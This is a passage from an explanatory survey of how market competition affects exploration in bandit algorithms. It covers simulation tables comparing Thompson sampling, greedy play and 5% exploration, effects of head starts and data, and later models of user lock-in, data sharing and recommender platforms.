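They compared Thompson sampling, greedy play and a rule that explores 5% of the time, on three kinds of problem. In the "needle in a haystack", one arm has a mean of 0.7 and the others 0.5. In the uniform problem, means lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. In the heavy-tailed problem, many means are close to 0 or 1. The table gives the market share of the algorithm named first, with a margin of error of at most 3 points.

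| Problem | Algorithms | Warm start of 20 users | 250 users | 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | Thompson against greedy | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Heavy-tailed | Thompson against 5% exploration | 30% | 89% | 90% |
| Heavy-tailed | Greedy against 5% exploration | 63% | 60% | 56% |
| Uniform | Thompson against greedy | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| Uniform | Thompson against 5% exploration | 41% | 47% | 55% |
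| Uniform | Greedy against 5% exploration | 50% | 46% | 45% |
| Needle | Thompson against greedy | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| Needle | Thompson against 5% exploration | 60% | 52% | 55% |
| Needle | Greedy against 5% exploration | 42% | 41% | 39% |

On the heavy-tailed problem, greedy play beats Thompson sampling after a short warm start but loses to it after a long one. Exploring lowers a firm's score there because some arms rarely give a reward. After 20 users, Thompson sampling is still testing such arms, while a greedy firm has often settled on a good one. After 500 users, Thompson sampling has finished testing them and has a higher score because it found a better arm. In the needle problem, no arm is much worse than the rest, so exploring barely lowers a firm's score, and Thompson sampling wins even after a short warm start.

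In theory, greedy play always wins when every user picks the better firm, but the needle problem is a clear exception. The main reason is that the greedy algorithm starts with the true prior in the theorems, but with a uniform prior over means between 0 and 1 in the simulations.

A firm that falls behind early seldom recovers. When Thompson sampling competed against greedy play on the heavy-tailed problem with a warm start of 20, all 2,000 users went to the same firm in at least half of the runs. On average, the last switch between firms came after 68 users. Aridor and colleagues call this a "death spiral", in which a firm with fewer users learns more slowly and so loses still more users. Their scoring method makes recovery harder, because a firm without users keeps its old score and can win users back only if its rival's score drops below that.

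An algorithm's average score can be a poor predictor of its market share. In the needle problem, a greedy firm either finds the best arm and scores slightly higher than Thompson sampling, or gets stuck and scores much lower. Users pick the firm with the higher score, so a lead of 0.01 wins as many of them as a lead of 0.2, and market share depends almost entirely on how often an algorithm is ahead. This helps explain why greedy play kept 56% of users against 5% exploration on the heavy-tailed problem, even after a warm start of 500.

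When 10% of users choose at random, the better algorithm has time to catch up. The table shows Thompson sampling's share against greedy play after a warm start of 20.

| Users | Heavy-tailed, no random users | Heavy-tailed, 10% random | Uniform, 10% random | Needle, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29% | 43% | 42% | 55% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 66% | 48% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 76% | 54% | 58% |

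Without random users, a longer game does not help Thompson sampling. With them, each firm is guaranteed about 100 users in the first 2,000 rounds and 500 in the first 10,000, which works like a warm start spread over the whole game. Thompson sampling still gains slowly, and on the uniform problem it needs between 5,000 and 10,000 users to overtake greedy play.

### Head starts

A firm that enters the market first can explore without losing users to a rival. Aridor and colleagues gave one firm, the incumbent, 200 extra users before its rival arrived. On the heavy-tailed problem, Thompson sampling then became the incumbent's best choice whatever the entrant did. The entrant's best reply was to play greedily, which won it 12% of the users who arrived after it did. It won 4.5% when it explored 5% of the time and 0.3% when it used Thompson sampling.

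An incumbent needs a long enough head start to benefit from Thompson sampling. With a head start of only 50 users against a greedy entrant, it won 67% of users with greedy play and 61% with Thompson sampling, presumably because its tests were still lowering its score when the entrant arrived.

A head start gives the incumbent both more data and an established score. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran one version in which the incumbent's algorithm discarded the data from the first 200 users and another in which those users didn't count toward its score. The table gives the incumbent's share against a greedy entrant on the heavy-tailed problem.

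| Incumbent's algorithm | No head start | Score only | Data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 31% | 66% | 85% | 88% |
| 5% exploration | 37% | 60% | 61% | 64% |
| Greedy | 50% | 67% | 67% | 70% |

An incumbent's data and its score each give it a large advantage on their own. Data help most when the incumbent uses Thompson sampling, because it tests arms during the 200 rounds, which gives it better data but a lower score. A greedy incumbent learns less from the same number of users, so its data give it no more of an advantage than its score does.

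These results bear on whether data keep new firms out of digital markets. Some economists, including Hal Varian, have argued that extra data bring diminishing returns, which would limit a large firm's lead. Aridor and colleagues object that this reasoning treats each learner in isolation, whereas under competition a small lead in data helps a firm win the next users and therefore collect more data. In their simulations, a lead of 200 users was enough to win 88% of the next 2,000, and the quality of the data mattered as well as the amount.

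Users were nevertheless better off when one firm had a head start. When each firm played its equilibrium strategy, regret over all users was lowest in this case, and close to that of a single firm running Thompson sampling for everyone. Regret was higher when both firms entered together and played greedily, and about the same as with one greedy monopolist. Adding more greedy firms did not reduce regret, and if anything increased it slightly, even though it is less likely that every firm gets stuck on a bad arm when there are more of them.

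### Too much competition and too little

Economists have debated whether competition makes firms more innovative since Joseph Schumpeter wrote about the question in 1942. One well-known answer is an inverted U, in which moderate competition encourages innovation more than either a monopoly or very intense competition. In most of this work, a better technology always helps a firm against its rivals, and the firm only has to decide whether it is worth the cost of development. In the duopoly, a firm can lose users by adopting a better algorithm, even if adopting it costs nothing.

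The two-arm example produces an inverted U directly. Suppose both firms are greedy and share 2,000 users equally, and one of them considers becoming the exploring firm. The number of users it would gain or lose depends on how many users choose at random:

| Share of users who choose at random | Change in the firm's expected users |
|---|---|
| 0% | −1,000 |
| 0.2% | −385 |
| 1% | +716 |
| 10% | +875 |
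| 50% | +498 |
| 100% | 0 |

If very few users choose a firm at random, the exploring firm waits too long for its first user. If very many do, it catches up almost at once, but few users are left who choose based on which firm is better.

Aridor and colleagues draw a similar curve across their three versions of user choice. When all users pick the better firm, a better algorithm never wins. When some users choose at random, it wins if it is much better, and when choice is smooth, a small edge is enough. If all users chose at random, firms would again have no reason to improve. In the simulations, another version of the curve runs from a monopolist to an incumbent with a head start, then to two firms that enter together, and finally to a late entrant. Of these, only the incumbent chose Thompson sampling on every kind of problem.

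The low-competition end of the curve depends on the assumption that a monopolist picks the simplest algorithm, greedy play, because it has every user whatever it does. A monopolist that earned more from satisfied users would want the best algorithm available. It would also learn faster than two competing firms, because it would have all the data.

The incentive to adopt a better algorithm can be weak under smooth choice, too. Adopting one is an equilibrium choice there under the mildest conditions, but it may raise a firm's share by less than one percentage point. Aridor and colleagues note that moving from greedy play to more advanced exploration takes considerable investment in software and training. A firm that had to pay for this might decide that the gain was too small.

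### Prices and commitment

The firms in the duopoly compete only on quality. If they could charge or pay users, the exploring firm in the two-arm example could offer its first user a little more than 0.1. That user would accept, and every later user would expect 0.633 from the exploring firm and 0.6 from its rival. The exploring firm would then win the whole market, unless the rival also cut its price.

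Aridor and colleagues agree that prices might prevent death spirals but leave the question to future work. Their model is meant for free services funded by advertising. A firm offering one cannot lower its price, so it would have to pay people to use an experimental version. Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki earlier studied firms that set prices while buyers learn about a new product. In their models the entrant cannot change the product, so it can affect how much buyers learn but cannot choose which alternatives to test.

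The firms also cannot change their algorithms in response to each other. The researchers defend this as realistic, since bandit software does not usually react to competitors, a rival's exploration is hard to observe, and market shares change for many other reasons. But a firm that could react might explore more. In the simulations, a firm's score stops changing once it has lost all its users, so the winner could safely test other arms until its own score had dropped almost to its rival's. None of the three simulated algorithms does this, so the simulations may understate how much a dominant firm would explore.

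### Users who stay

Each user in the duopoly arrives once, so no user benefits from what a firm learns by experimenting on them. Two later models change this, with different results.

*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models users who choose a platform at the start, stay for the whole game and care about their total reward. All users play in every round, so a platform with more users learns faster and serves each of them better.

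When firms learn only from their own users, a worse algorithm can keep its users. Suppose the best algorithm would give each user a total reward of 120 if it served 100 users but only 100 if it served one, while a worse algorithm gives each user 105 when it serves 100. If all 100 users are on the worse platform, a user who switched alone would get 100 instead of 105, so nobody leaves, although each user would get 120 if they all moved together.

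Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when platforms keep their data separate, any quality between these two extremes (100 to 120 in this example) can occur in equilibrium. Competition guarantees users only the quality that the best algorithm could provide if it had one user. If one platform enters first and attracts everyone, it has no reason to offer more than that minimum.

Requiring platforms to share data, as some policy reports have proposed, removes this form of lock-in but brings back free-riding. Each user would rather be on a platform that explores little and uses what the other platform finds out, so a platform that explored the amount that is best for users overall would lose them. For a choice between one safe and one risky arm, the researchers find that all symmetric equilibria with shared data give users the same level of quality. Without discounting, this level lies strictly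 between the worst and the best outcomes with separate data. Whether sharing helps users thus depends on which equilibrium the market would otherwise have reached.

These results are consistent with the duopoly theorems. If users care only about the first round, the amount of data a platform collects later is irrelevant to them, and the range of equilibria shrinks to one point, at which users get the greedy play they want. Greedy play is bad for them only if they are still present in later rounds.

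*How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) studies a single user who can move between two content platforms, such as YouTube and TikTok, at any moment. Each platform can recommend mainstream content, which the user likes with probability c, or one of two kinds of niche content. The user likes one niche kind with probability α and the other with probability 1 − α, but neither the user nor the platforms know at first which kind the user prefers. Only niche recommendations provide information about the user's taste.

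Suppose α is 0.8 and c is 0.7. A greedy platform recommends niche content only if it is at least 83% sure which kind the user prefers. A platform that looks ahead accepts a lower level of confidence, which depends on how heavily it discounts the future:

| Discount rate | Recommends niche content when its confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 5 | 76% |
| No concern for the future | 83% |

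A monopolist uses its own discount rate to decide how much to explore. Cao and colleagues prove that two competing platforms both use the user's rate instead. If the platforms' rate is 0.5 and the user's is 5, competition raises the confidence needed to recommend niche content from 56% to 76%, so the platforms explore less. A platform that recommended niche content at 70% confidence would lose the user to a rival that recommended mainstream content. If the user were more patient than the platforms, competition would make them explore more.

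In this model, competing platforms do exactly what the user would choose, including exploring. The user who accepts an uncertain recommendation also gets the better ones that follow, which never happens in the duopoly of Aridor and colleagues. The two models agree if the user does not care about the future, since greedy play is then best for the user. The good result for users also depends on platforms not learning across users. Without such learning, a platform cannot use other people's data to keep a user on a worse algorithm, as it can in the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues.

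Competition also changes what a platform gains from developing an algorithm that looks ahead. When users are impatient, the upgrade is worth more to a monopolist, but the monopolist may use it to experiment more than users would like. When competing platforms upgrade, users always benefit, but part of each platform's gain comes from taking the other's users. At intermediate development costs, both platforms upgrade and end up with lower total profits than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

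All these models assume that users agree on which arms are best or that there is only one user. When tastes differ, the users a platform wins may not be typical. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), each user has a fixed favourite platform, which they sometimes choose out of habit, and otherwise they choose whichever platform serves them best. A platform therefore learns from a mixture of loyal users and people it already serves better than its rivals do. Without loyal users, it would get no data from people it serves badly, and it could become too specialised to win them back. Loyal users, like the random users in the duopoly, give a platform data that it could not have won through quality.
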